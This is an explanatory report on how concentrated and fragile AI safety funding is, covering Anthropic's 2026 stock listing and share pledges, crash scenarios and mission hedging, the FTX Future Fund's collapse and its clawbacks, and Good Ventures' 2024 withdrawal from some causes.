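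Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together account for 71% of the money that the main grantmakers expect to give in 2026. The main donor behind each of them owns or has bought shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. The donors behind Longview and Astralis are mostly unnamed. Even Astralis, which takes no AI company money, may have donors who own technology shares as ordinary investors.

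These assets don't always rise and fall together. Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals, so one may gain customers that the other loses. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic's shares fell 1.4% while the Nasdaq index rose about 6%. Such differences matter less in a general loss of confidence in AI, which would lower the value of both companies, and probably of Meta and Google as well.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

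Anthropic's founders and staff are likely to become the next large group of donors, and their wealth is mainly shares in one company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing required for a public sale, is dated October 26. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The sale raised $81.3 billion and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) compares the amount raised with the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

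The listing made three sets of promised donations easier to value. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes them:

- Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. It has announced no timetable for giving the money away.
- About half of the staff have pledged shares to charity. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer ones. The news site TechCrunch estimated the pledges at $23 billion and the matching shares at $53 billion.
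- The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have yet to settle the recipients, amounts or timing.

TechCrunch valued the first two at a combined $156 billion, based on a share price of about $95. The commitments are in shares, so their dollar value changes with the share price. The table scales TechCrunch's estimate to later prices and leaves out the founders' pledges.

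| 2026 | Share price | Company fund, staff pledges and matching |
|---|---|---|
| November 18 (offer price) | $83.00 | $136 billion |
| November 19 (first close) | $97.17 | $160 billion |
| November 23 | $87.64 | $144 billion |
| November 24 | $81.91 | $135 billion |
| December 4 | $91.88 | $151 billion |

The price fell as low as $75.61 during trading on November 24, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). The last price in the table comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026), which reports that the shares had risen 11% that day. That rise added about $15 billion to the value of the commitments, eight times what the main grantmakers expect to give to AI safety in all of 2026.

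A rising share price can increase the number of shares in the company's fund as well as their value. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported to be the offer price. The first addition would come at about $124.50 a share.

For now, most of these donors can't protect themselves by selling. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Most holders must then wait up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, unless the restriction ends early after the company's first-quarter results. Many employees can't give away most of their shares before then either. The founders face limits for up to a year, though they can sell some shares after about six months.

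After a big technology listing, a six-month wait has usually meant a lower share price. In *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*, Phillips (2026) looked at the six biggest technology listings from Facebook's in 2012 onward. Five of the stocks were below their first-day close six months later, and three had lost more than half their value within a year. Six companies are too few to support a forecast, but they show how much a pledge could shrink before a donor can act on it.

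The founders have one less reason than most to keep their shares afterwards, because they can give away their ordinary shares and still control the company. A special class of stock, which carries no right to profits, gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

Nothing requires this money to go to AI safety research. Anthropic's other announced gifts include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area and $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs.

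### The $40 billion projection

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that new AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, though less than a tenth of all American giving. The figure builds on Ransohoff's estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving would reach that level only if both companies list and keep their value, and donors spend about 10% of the assets each year.

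Berger had been more cautious at a public discussion in July, recorded in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* He accepted about $400 billion in assets and 10% a year as reasonable rough numbers, but stressed that they depend on "two specific and potentially volatile companies" and that the range of outcomes is much wider than a single figure suggests. About half of the money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation and the rest to individuals connected with Anthropic.

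Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who debated him, thought the estimate could be far too high or far too low. He argued that wealthy Americans have tended to give 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year, even during earlier efforts to get them to give more. At 1.5%, $400 billion would yield $6 billion a year. But donors who believe AI will transform the world within a decade or two have a reason to spend quickly, while their money can still influence the outcome.

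Much of the disagreement concerns donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose the recipients later. Fortune (2026) puts the funds' annual payout at around a quarter of their assets. Berger put it at about 20%, and Reich at 15–20%. Reich objects that these figures are averages. Some donors empty their accounts within a few years and others leave them untouched for life, because the law sets no minimum payout.

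If 5% of the $40 billion a year reached AI safety, that $2 billion would exceed everything the main grantmakers expect to give the field in 2026. If it came from thousands of Anthropic employees, each giving a small amount, the field would look far safer by the usual measure of concentration, because the effective number of funders would rise from about 3 to about 13. But more than half of the field's money would depend on Anthropic's share price, and a single bad year at the company could cost the field more than its entire 2026 budget. Stan makes a similar point about groups that scrutinise AI companies from outside, calling their work "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

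### If AI shares crashed

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026), Manifund co-founder Austin Chen asks how the field would cope if the valuations or revenue of Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers fell by about 80% within two years. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the OpenAI Foundation and the companies' employees, are heavily exposed to AI. One commenter on his draft reported an estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, of a 10% chance of such a crash and would have guessed higher, but both figures are only guesses.

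An 80% fall from the December 4 price would leave Anthropic's shares at about $18 and cut the company fund, staff pledges and matching from $151 billion to about $30 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's stake would fall from about $325 billion to $65 billion, assuming it still owns 26% and starting from the valuation proposed in October. What remained would still be many times the field's budget. The $250 million that Manifund expects the foundation to give to AI safety in 2026 is less than 0.1% of its $325 billion stake. The foundation could keep giving that much after a crash if it found buyers for its shares and didn't cut its programmes to preserve what was left.

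Tuna and Moskovitz are less able to keep up their giving after a loss. Tuna has said that they are approaching "a spend-down rate", which gradually uses up a fortune, according to Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy. A donor who gives away a tenth of a fortune each year can't lose most of it and keep giving the same amount for long. Since Coefficient supplies more than half of the expected money for 2026, the field is more exposed to losses in this couple's investments than to losses in the much larger sums at OpenAI and Anthropic. The couple's investments are also among the least well documented.

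The harm from losing Anthropic money would also depend on when the loss came. An organisation still on its 2025 budget would mainly lose the growth it had hoped for, but one that had doubled its staff in expectation of the money would have to dismiss people. The collapse of FTX in 2022 had earlier cut off donations that depended on one volatile asset.

Chen's commenters and other defenders of the present arrangement have several replies, which hold up better in some kinds of crash than in others. AI progress could stall and investors react, or the companies could lose their value while the technology keeps improving, perhaps because competition has driven prices down. The Nasdaq index lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, while use of the internet kept growing.

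Anthropic could keep training models for some time even if its share price collapsed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing and that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. Its reported loss of about $80 billion for that period came from an accounting revaluation of notes as the company's value rose. But Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so a fall in revenue would threaten its research much sooner than a fall in the share price alone.

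### Money already set aside

Donors may have sold their shares before a crash, or moved them into charitable accounts. Cash in such an account is well protected whether or not AI keeps advancing, because it no longer depends on AI companies. Even without investment returns, a fund that paid out a quarter of its balance every year would still have 42% of its money after three years.

Shares in a charitable account remain exposed to price falls until the account's manager sells them. Donors can take the tax deduction when they transfer the shares and postpone every other decision, so a large sum may be legally reserved for charity and still lose 80% of its value. A pledge of a fixed number of shares gives no protection against a fall in the share price.

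For the first part of Chen's two years, until spring 2027, most of Anthropic's staff can sell few of their shares, so they would still hold almost all of them in a crash. After that, they can largely choose how exposed to be. If they sell, the field's funding will be more secure even before any of the money reaches a grantee.

### Less need for the money

One of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might be "fine", because money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI had stalled. Another thought a crash would make AI much less likely to start rapidly improving itself soon, and wondered whether Chinese companies would stall as well. Chen thought they probably would.

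The argument is reasonable if the crash comes from a technical stall. Researchers would have more time, and some might become cheaper to hire as companies cut staff. But a field that had laid off half its people would be badly placed if progress resumed.

If AI progress continues, the argument fails altogether. Chen gives the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival's system. Anthropic's employees would lose most of their wealth, but dangerous AI would be no further away. The need for outside research might even grow, because companies under financial pressure could cut safety teams at the same time as donors cut grants.

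### Mission hedging

A donor may also hold AI shares on purpose, as a form of mission hedging, which means investing to have the most money when it would do the most for the donor's mission. A charity worried about climate change might buy oil shares, for example, because high oil profits would tend to go with high emissions. Similarly, AI shares should be worth most when AI is advancing fastest and safety research is most urgent.

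An example shows when this works. Suppose $100 million in AI shares is equally likely to rise to $180 million or fall to $20 million, so its average value is unchanged. Suppose also that a dollar does three times as much good when AI is advancing fast as when it has stalled, and that a rise in the shares always goes with fast progress. The table compares the shares with $100 million in cash. One unit is the good that $1 million does when AI has stalled.

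| Share of crashes that leave AI progress intact | Average good done with AI shares | Average good done with cash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | 200 |
| Half | 290 | 250 |
| All | 300 | 300 |

If AI progress stalls in every crash, holding AI shares as a hedge does 40% more good than holding cash. This advantage shrinks as more crashes leave progress intact, and disappears if all of them do. When a crash leaves progress intact, the donor with AI shares has a fifth as much money as the donor with cash, and each dollar still does three times as much good as it would in a stall.

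The example also overstates the value of the hedge, because it treats the last dollar as being as useful as the first. Coefficient's shortage of grantmakers suggests otherwise, since a windfall may sit unspent. Losses in a crash would do harm faster than a windfall could be put to use, and a laboratory that has lost its staff can't simply be rebuilt when prices recover. Both considerations favour holding some AI shares along with enough cash to cover several years of grants.

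Much of the present exposure may not be a deliberate hedge. Anthropic's staff received their shares as pay, and the OpenAI Foundation owns its stake because of how OpenAI is organised. Donors who wanted to hedge would weigh the benefit against the conflict of interest of owning part of a company whose risks their grantees study, then decide how much to hold and sell the rest. Most of Anthropic's employees can't make that choice before spring 2027.

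## The collapse of the FTX Future Fund and what became of its grantees

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 and stopped less than nine months later, when FTX went bankrupt. Most of its money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. His fortune had once reached an estimated $22 billion, and he had promised to give it all away, as Kahn reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (2022).

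The Future Fund's staff planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. Even $100 million was more than double Open Philanthropy's estimated spending on AI safety in 2023, although the Future Fund also supported work on pandemics, economic growth and effective altruism.

### Grants and regranting in 2022

The FTX Future Fund's staff wanted to learn how to give away large sums quickly, so they tried several methods at once. They held a three-week open call that drew more than 1,700 applications, gave budgets to outside regrantors, and made some grants on their own initiative. In June, the fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

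| Method | All causes | AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 ($31 million) | 60 ($11 million) |
| Open call | 69 ($26 million) | 15 ($5 million) |
| Fund staff | 25 ($73 million) | 1 (about $4 million) |
| **Total** | **262 ($132 million)** | **76 ($20 million)** |

The staff's AI figure is what remains after subtracting the other two methods, and rounding explains why the dollar amounts don't add up exactly.

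More than 100 regrantors received budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each for a six-month trial. A regrantor who found a promising project sent a recommendation to the fund. Staff checked it mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors for the amount and quality of their grantmaking, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund itself later backed the projects they had started. By June, more than half had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budget and received more.

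Regrantors made 79% of the AI grants, compared with 58% of the grants for other causes. Their largest grant was $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit that was building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. They also gave up to $490,000 for a summer course in machine learning safety and up to $250,000 to AI Impacts to repeat a survey of AI researchers about when machines would outperform people. Across all causes, 110 of their 168 grants were under $50,000, and more than 20 gave university students between $3,000 and $20,000 for a summer of study or research, mostly on AI safety.

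The staff thought the programme worked well, because they would not otherwise have heard of most of these projects. But it also meant that many of the fund's AI grantees were individuals at the start of their careers. A student who loses a first grant has much less to show other funders than an organisation does, with its staff, accounts and past work. In November 2022, the regrantors who had vouched for such students lost their budgets too.

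### What the fund had promised and paid

The usual figure for the fund's commitments is $160 million, which Kahn gives as the total by September 1, 2022. This is consistent with the June update, in which the staff reported $132 million in grants and investments and expected to add about $25 million soon, for a total of about $157 million.

But the figure counts awards, some of which never became grants. One was $7.5 million for Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems. Its founder, Max Roser, told Kahn that the trustees had looked into the offer and turned it down. Manifund's Trace figures for 2022 may also include money that recipients never received or later gave back.

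The $160 million also doesn't show how much had reached recipients by November, and later disclosures and court filings show only part of it. In 2022, FTX and related entities paid about $38.5 million to four recipients that work on AI safety or support people who do: Effective Ventures, the Center for AI Safety, Lightcone Infrastructure and the Alignment Research Center. Some of that may have come from other parts of FTX's philanthropy.

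Counts of unpaid grants omit another loss, the money that the fund had set aside but not yet awarded. The fund had set aside more than $100 million for regrantors, who had used $31 million by mid-June. Awards of every kind between then and September 1 came to only about $28 million, so even if regrantors had made all of them, they would still have had more than $40 million left. The fund hadn't promised that money to anyone, but some of it would probably have gone to AI safety.

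Estimates of how much the fund awarded to AI safety differ by date and definition. The fund's own count in June was $20 million. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, an article from December 2022, gives $30 million, close to the $32 million in the later tally of AI safety grants from February to August. The $32 million is about a fifth of everything the fund had awarded, and more than two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy is thought to have given to AI safety in all of 2023.

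### The $530 million figure

The New York Times reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, an article about the threat to safety funding, repeated the figure. But $500 million of that money went to one company, Anthropic.

That $500 million was an investment, for which FTX received Anthropic shares. After the bankruptcy, those shares belonged to the estate, the pool of assets used to repay a failed company's creditors. FTX's new managers later asked the court to approve a procedure for selling the shares and reported "significant appreciation" in their value, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The managers could therefore recover the money by selling the shares to other investors, without asking Anthropic to return anything.

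Without the investment, the $530 million falls to $30 million, which is a better measure of what FTX had given or promised to AI safety projects. Even $30 million overstates what those projects lost, because some had already received and spent their grants.

### The resignation and the unpaid grants

The fund's team resigned on November 10, 2022, as Reynolds reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). Some accounts give the date as November 11, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, but Reynolds's story had appeared by eight that morning. Five people signed the public letter, including the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, and the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. They doubted the legitimacy of the businesses that had supplied the money and expected many committed grants to go unpaid.

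The effect on a grantee depended partly on the payment schedule. A student with a grant for the summer of 2022 had probably finished the work by November. Grantees on longer awards had often received only part of the money. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, had received $1.6 million of a three-year, $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family foundation. People who had just started a project, or were about to, might have received nothing.

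Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with Future Fund grants of more than $100,000 each. University projects had been due to receive more than $13 million in total. Lionel Levine, a Cornell mathematician, for example, had been awarded $1.5 million to support him, his students and collaborators in research on the theory of AI alignment.

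### How a clawback works

Whether a bankruptcy estate can claw back a grant depends mainly on when the failed company paid it, the company's finances and intentions at the time, and what the company received in return.

American law is particularly strict about payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing, to stop a failing company from paying favoured creditors while the rest get nothing. For FTX, this period began on August 13, 2022. A grant promised in spring and paid in September was at risk of being clawed back, because the payment could count as settling an old debt.

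The estate can also reclaim "fraudulent transfers" made in the two years before the filing. This period covers all the Future Fund's grants, because the fund was less than nine months old. State laws can let an estate reach back further, often four years. A recipient need not have taken part in any fraud. The estate can recover a payment by proving that the company made it with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors. It can also recover a payment without proving intent if the company was insolvent and received much less than the payment was worth. A donor normally gets nothing of financial value for a gift, so without proof of intent, the dispute is mainly about whether the company was already insolvent.

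A recipient can defend itself by showing that it accepted the money in good faith and gave value in return. Most grantees could probably have shown good faith, but value was harder to show because courts consider what the payer received. A contractor who had built software for FTX could cite the software as value, while a researcher who had studied AI alignment might have done excellent work without giving FTX anything its customers could recover.

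Spending the money doesn't remove the obligation to return it. According to the estate's complaint, FTX paid Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on March 3, July 8, July 13, August 18, September 20 and October 3, 2022. The last three payments fell within the 90-day clawback period before FTX's bankruptcy filing, and all six fell within the two-year period.

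In 1998 Congress passed a law that protects some charitable donations by individuals from such claims, but not donations by companies. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, argued in an online discussion of the estate's lawsuit that extending the law to companies and foundations would be a substantial improvement. Another participant replied that this wouldn't have helped in a case like FTX's, because the law gives no protection when the donor intended to defraud creditors.

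They also differed on who should bear the loss. Habryka considered the law "kind of broken" and pointed out that some judges had called for better protection for nonprofits even while ruling against them. The other participant stressed that a charity had at least got some work done with the money, while FTX's customers had got nothing for it. If the clawback period were shorter, the owner of a failing company could give its remaining money to favoured charities and leave the creditors unpaid.

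### Why recipients stopped spending

In early February 2023, FTX asked everyone who had received money from the bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month, and warned that it might sue those who did not. The request didn't mention the Future Fund. When Howcroft asked whether the FTX Foundation was part of the bankruptcy, FTX's representatives declined to say. Grantees who wanted to return their money therefore couldn't be sure whom to repay.

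Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen grantees had contacted him, with grants ranging from $100,000 to $2 million. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and he expected many to "sit tight". A lawyer could cost people with small grants a large part of the sum in dispute. Some grantees also worried about owing tax on a grant received in 2022 and returned in a later year.

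Grantees who kept working risked having to repay the money later from other income, but stopping could mean abandoning a project over a repayment claim that never came. Holding money back left less to fund their work, so the bankruptcy could interrupt the work even of people whom the fund had paid in full.

Some grantees held the money back for moral reasons. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests, had received $1.25 million. According to ARC's *Funding from FTX*, its staff concluded in 2022 that the money belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC could act on that view fairly easily because it had spent less than half the grant and had other supporters willing to replace the money. Its staff acknowledged that the question was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants, especially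 on projects they would not have started without FTX.

The sums held by individual grantees could be small. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow’s Mite*, a grantee with $6,000 left over concluded that nobody could earn stolen money after the fact, and that it was best to return it to the victims or donate it.

Habryka faced the opposite problem, because Lightcone had spent or committed nearly all its FTX money before the collapse. He spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, and almost all of them advised him to wait before answering the estate. Anything he told its lawyers could be used against Lightcone, and it was still unclear whether the estate could settle. He later thought following this advice had been something of a mistake. The estate's complaint cited Lightcone's failure to reply.

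### How the claims ended

Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and other projects, made the largest known repayment among groups close to AI safety. According to *EV updates*, the two charities paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The American charity paid about $22.5 million of this. In return, the estate gave up its claim to roughly $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. Those payments were harder to reclaim, partly because those from 2018 were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy.

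The repayment came from FTX's own money and from other donors who had agreed to this use of their money. Effective Ventures also decided to turn its projects into independent organisations over the next one to two years. Its leaders said they saw the disadvantages of keeping so many projects within one legal structure much more clearly after the events of 2022. A claim against one charity could threaten the funds of every project inside it, including those that had received nothing from FTX.

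ARC had returned its grant by 2024, after deducting its legal and administrative costs. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford University had agreed to return all its FTX gifts, which the estate put at about $5.5 million. ProPublica reached its own agreement in November 2023.

Lightcone repaid a smaller part of its money, after a much longer dispute. It had received about $4 million, and the estate asked for $5 million, including a $1 million deposit that FTX had paid towards buying a former hotel in Berkeley. Lightcone completed the purchase on November 4, 2022, a week before the bankruptcy. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* repeated the estate's claim that the whole $5 million had helped buy the hotel. Habryka replied that most of the $4 million had paid for offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and that the company handling the sale still held the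 deposit.

Lightcone first offered about $700,000, most of what it had left. The estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer, then sued. They settled by late 2024 for $1.7 million, a little over 40% of what Lightcone had received. Legal fees took roughly another 15%. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organisation helped Lightcone pay, with part of the money to come out of later grants, so future support for Lightcone would partly pay for work that FTX had already funded.

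The organisation that had kept its grant could end the matter by repaying it. The one that had spent its grant repaid a smaller share but was sued, and the lawsuit took up much of its director's time. Habryka had tried to raise money specifically to repay FTX's creditors, but Open Philanthropy declined to contribute.

The estate also investigated the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. On October 25, 2023, the estate's lawyers asked the court for permission to demand the centre's records of at least $6.5 million in payments, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). FTX made the payments between May and September 2022, so some may have fallen within the 90 days before its bankruptcy. crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety* reports that the lawyers said the centre had not voluntarily accounted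 for the money, despite a phone call in August and emails in October. The request was not a finding of wrongdoing or a demand for repayment.

For most grantees, the threat ended in November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy filing, when the deadline passed for the estate to bring new clawback suits in the American bankruptcy court. Grantees remained exposed if the estate had already sued them or if they had agreed to extend the deadline. Those outside the United States might still have faced claims under their own country's law (New Zealand's limit, for example, is six years), but the estate had little reason to hire foreign lawyers to recover a small grant. At least one grantee set the money aside until the deadline passed, then donated it to charities working on global poverty.

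Suits the estate had filed before the deadline continued. In December 2025, a Delaware judge removed three defendants from a $27 million clawback case (Sullivan, *3 Escape FTX Recovery Trust's $27M Clawback Suit In Del*, 2025).

### Emergency funding

Open Philanthropy made the main rescue effort by inviting the Future Fund's grantees to apply for replacement money. Open Philanthropy's *Application form for grantees impacted by recent events* lists three groups who could apply:

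- grantees who had not received some or all of the money promised to them;
- grantees who had received money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or depositors;
- grantees whose funding the collapse had affected in some other way.

Their work also had to concern AI risk, biosecurity or building a community of people who work on the long-term future. In the Future Fund's June figures, AI, biosecurity and effective altruism accounted for 167 of the 262 grants and $84 million of the $132 million. Many of the other grantees, who worked on subjects such as economic growth, probably had to seek funding elsewhere.

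Open Philanthropy kept the application short. Grantees could reuse the proposals they had sent to the Future Fund, and the staff aimed to answer urgent requests by the applicant's deadline and most others within six weeks. But they didn't promise to honour another funder's commitments. They applied the same standards as in their other programmes, though they gave some weight to continuity, and they expected those standards to rise. They warned that a sizeable fraction of applicants might get nothing.

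Open Philanthropy also did not offer to insure grantees against clawbacks. One person in the discussion of the rescue had suggested this as a cheap way to let people keep working. Another replied that insurance could make lawsuits more likely. A bankruptcy estate has little reason to sue a student who can't pay, but more reason if a wealthy foundation has promised to pay instead.

Open Philanthropy eventually gave $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers or find new work. That was less than five times the award promised to Korbinian Kettnaker, the Cambridge student described below. The total excludes Open Philanthropy's support for affected organisations, which it listed with its other grants.

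Other emergency funding was smaller or harder to distinguish from ordinary grantmaking. Nonlinear, a small effective altruism organisation that had received a Future Fund grant, offered bridge funding of less than $10,000 per grantee. The money came from its staff and individual donors, and the application form took under ten minutes to complete. Nonlinear later closed the scheme and referred people to Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

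The LTFF was another natural place for individuals to apply. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the fund had paid 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. But most of that period came before the collapse, and the totals don't show how much went to former Future Fund grantees. The LTFF had also received about $750,000 from FTX through Effective Ventures, though its ordinary donors didn't have to pay for the settlement.

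The rescue helped some people stay in the field, but it also increased the field's dependence on Open Philanthropy. Before November 2022, a researcher whom Open Philanthropy had turned down could apply to a large fund with a different ultimate donor. Afterwards, many of the same people applied to Open Philanthropy at the same time, while it was raising its standards.

### What became of the grantees

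The grantees' later history can't show how much harm the collapse did, because there is no comparison group of similar projects that kept their funding. Organisations that survived are also easier to trace than people who took other jobs, and the Future Fund staff who might have followed up on the grants had resigned. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and the resulting attention brought new money to AI safety, so some grantees may have recovered because of good timing.

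The table covers eleven recipients with a documented history. Some worked directly on AI safety, while others funded it, trained people or supported related research.

| Recipient | Money from FTX or its charities | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million received | Continued with other supporters; returned the grant |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million received | Continued; the estate sought its records in 2023 |
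| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4 million received | Shrank; survived on money from other donors |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | $13.9 million awarded | Continued; began separating from Effective Ventures |
| Longview Philanthropy | $15 million awarded | Continued and later grew |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $750,000 received | Continued until it closed in August 2026 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $5 million awarded | The settlement left no gap in its budget |
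| Manifold Markets | $1 million investment | Continued; Austin Chen of Manifold co-founded Manifund |
| Topos Institute | Declined the funding | Kept its plans for a research retreat in January 2023 |
| Nonlinear | Grant received | Ran a small emergency fund for other grantees |
| Korbinian Kettnaker | $158,000 awarded, none paid | Left Cambridge in February 2023 |

Most of the organisations had some protection that individual grantees lacked. ARC had unspent money and other supporters, and Longview could turn to the other wealthy donors it advises. Topos, a research institute, had planned a retreat with FTX money, but eight days after the bankruptcy it announced that it had declined the funding and would still hold the event (Topos Institute, *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation*, 2022).

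Lightcone was more exposed because it had expanded while money was plentiful. FTX's staff had encouraged it to grow quickly, and it bought the hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it as a venue for conferences and research visits. Interest on the mortgage was about $1 million a year, which Lightcone still owed after FTX collapsed. It ran out of money in early 2023 and stayed in debt until about the third quarter. Over that period, its yearly budget fell from about $8 million to $3 million.

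Buterin and another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, Jed McCaleb, gave Lightcone $1 million each in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund continued to support it, and renting out the hotel brought in about $1.8 million in 2024. FTX's collapse can't explain the whole cut in Lightcone's budget, because Good Ventures also stopped funding it.

The Future Fund had bought a stake in Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events, rather than giving it a grant. The fund had also been the largest sponsor of regranting. After it failed, Manifund adopted a form of regranting much like the fund's own, and Manifund's regrants gave Timaeus its start.

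The collapse also affected individuals who had no reserves, such as Kettnaker. In October 2022 he began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, which he expected to take four years. The Future Fund had promised him $158,000 towards tuition of about £27,000 a year and a yearly stipend of £18,000. He had expected the money in time to pay his first end-of-term bill, but none of it had arrived when FTX collapsed.

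His college gave him until January 31, 2023, to find other funding. He couldn't, so he asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year and left on February 1, less than twelve weeks after the bankruptcy.

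## When a surviving funder changes its mind

The FTX Future Fund's grantees lost their funding because its donor went bankrupt. A funder with plenty of money can also cause a shock by dropping a subject, raising its standard for grants, losing the staff who handled them, or deciding so late that applicants have taken other jobs. Recipients then keep what they have already received, because there is no bankruptcy estate to reclaim it, but they may still have to replace most of their income within months.

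Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in January 2025 that AI safety organisations often got 80% of their funding from one donor, Good Ventures. If that donor leaves such an organisation, the others have to give five times as much to maintain its budget. If their giving doesn't change, reserves equal to six months of costs would last seven and a half months.

### The 2024 withdrawal

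In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a "handful of sub-causes" and, by default, stop expanding into new ones. It said the areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. By Coefficient's later figures, it gave $168 million to AI safety in 2024. If AI safety counted as one focus area, the withdrawal removed less than $17 million a year from it.

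The announcement didn't name the areas. Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI*, grouped them into four categories of his own:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation;
- problems that would remain even if researchers learned to align AI, such as whether digital minds have feelings and how to regulate explosive growth;
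- the rationality community, a movement devoted to better reasoning that took an early interest in AI risk, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Lightcone and LessWrong;
- outreach to high school students, such as the Non-Trivial programme.

Good Ventures said the main reason was its leaders' limited attention. It had added many new areas in a few years, each of which took up their time, and it wanted to concentrate on work they believed in more strongly. It stressed that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

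In the public discussion that followed, Moskovitz said that a grant took energy, stress and political influence as well as money, and that he thought money was the least scarce of these. For years he had deferred to Open Philanthropy in areas where he had little conviction, "until it became too much". He was also tired of discovering that he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed. Many readers thought he was concerned about his reputation, but he considered that reading too narrow. He had first tried to exclude individual grants, but couldn't tell from a proposal which ones he would later regret, so he excluded whole categories.

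The decision also affected areas that Good Ventures continued to fund. Alexander Berger apologised to the grantees for the surprise and said that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention. Habryka predicted that Open Philanthropy's staff could no longer make a good part of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed that the loss was not trivial, but said that whether it was "huge" was a matter of judgement.

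Part of the withdrawal lasted only about fifteen months, but the reversal came too late to help any group that had already let its staff go. On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, case by case. The list did not include the rationality community. A day later, Coefficient Giving still cited some conservative groups as an example of work that might not suit Good Ventures.

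### Exit grants and Lightcone Infrastructure

Good Ventures told the immediately affected grantees before announcing its withdrawal, but the announcement gave no timetable for ending their support. The best-documented exit grant, a final payment meant to soften the end of funding, came a year before the withdrawal. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) lists $2.96 million over two years, of which $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects and $370,000 was an exit grant for the rest of Lightcone's work.

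Habryka says the Open Philanthropy refusal that led to that exit grant came unexpectedly, after six months of delays and while he still expected to send the funder more of his plans. One of the projects Open Philanthropy declined to support was Lightspeed Grants, a system for helping several donors give through one process. Lightcone had built it partly to bring more funders into the field.

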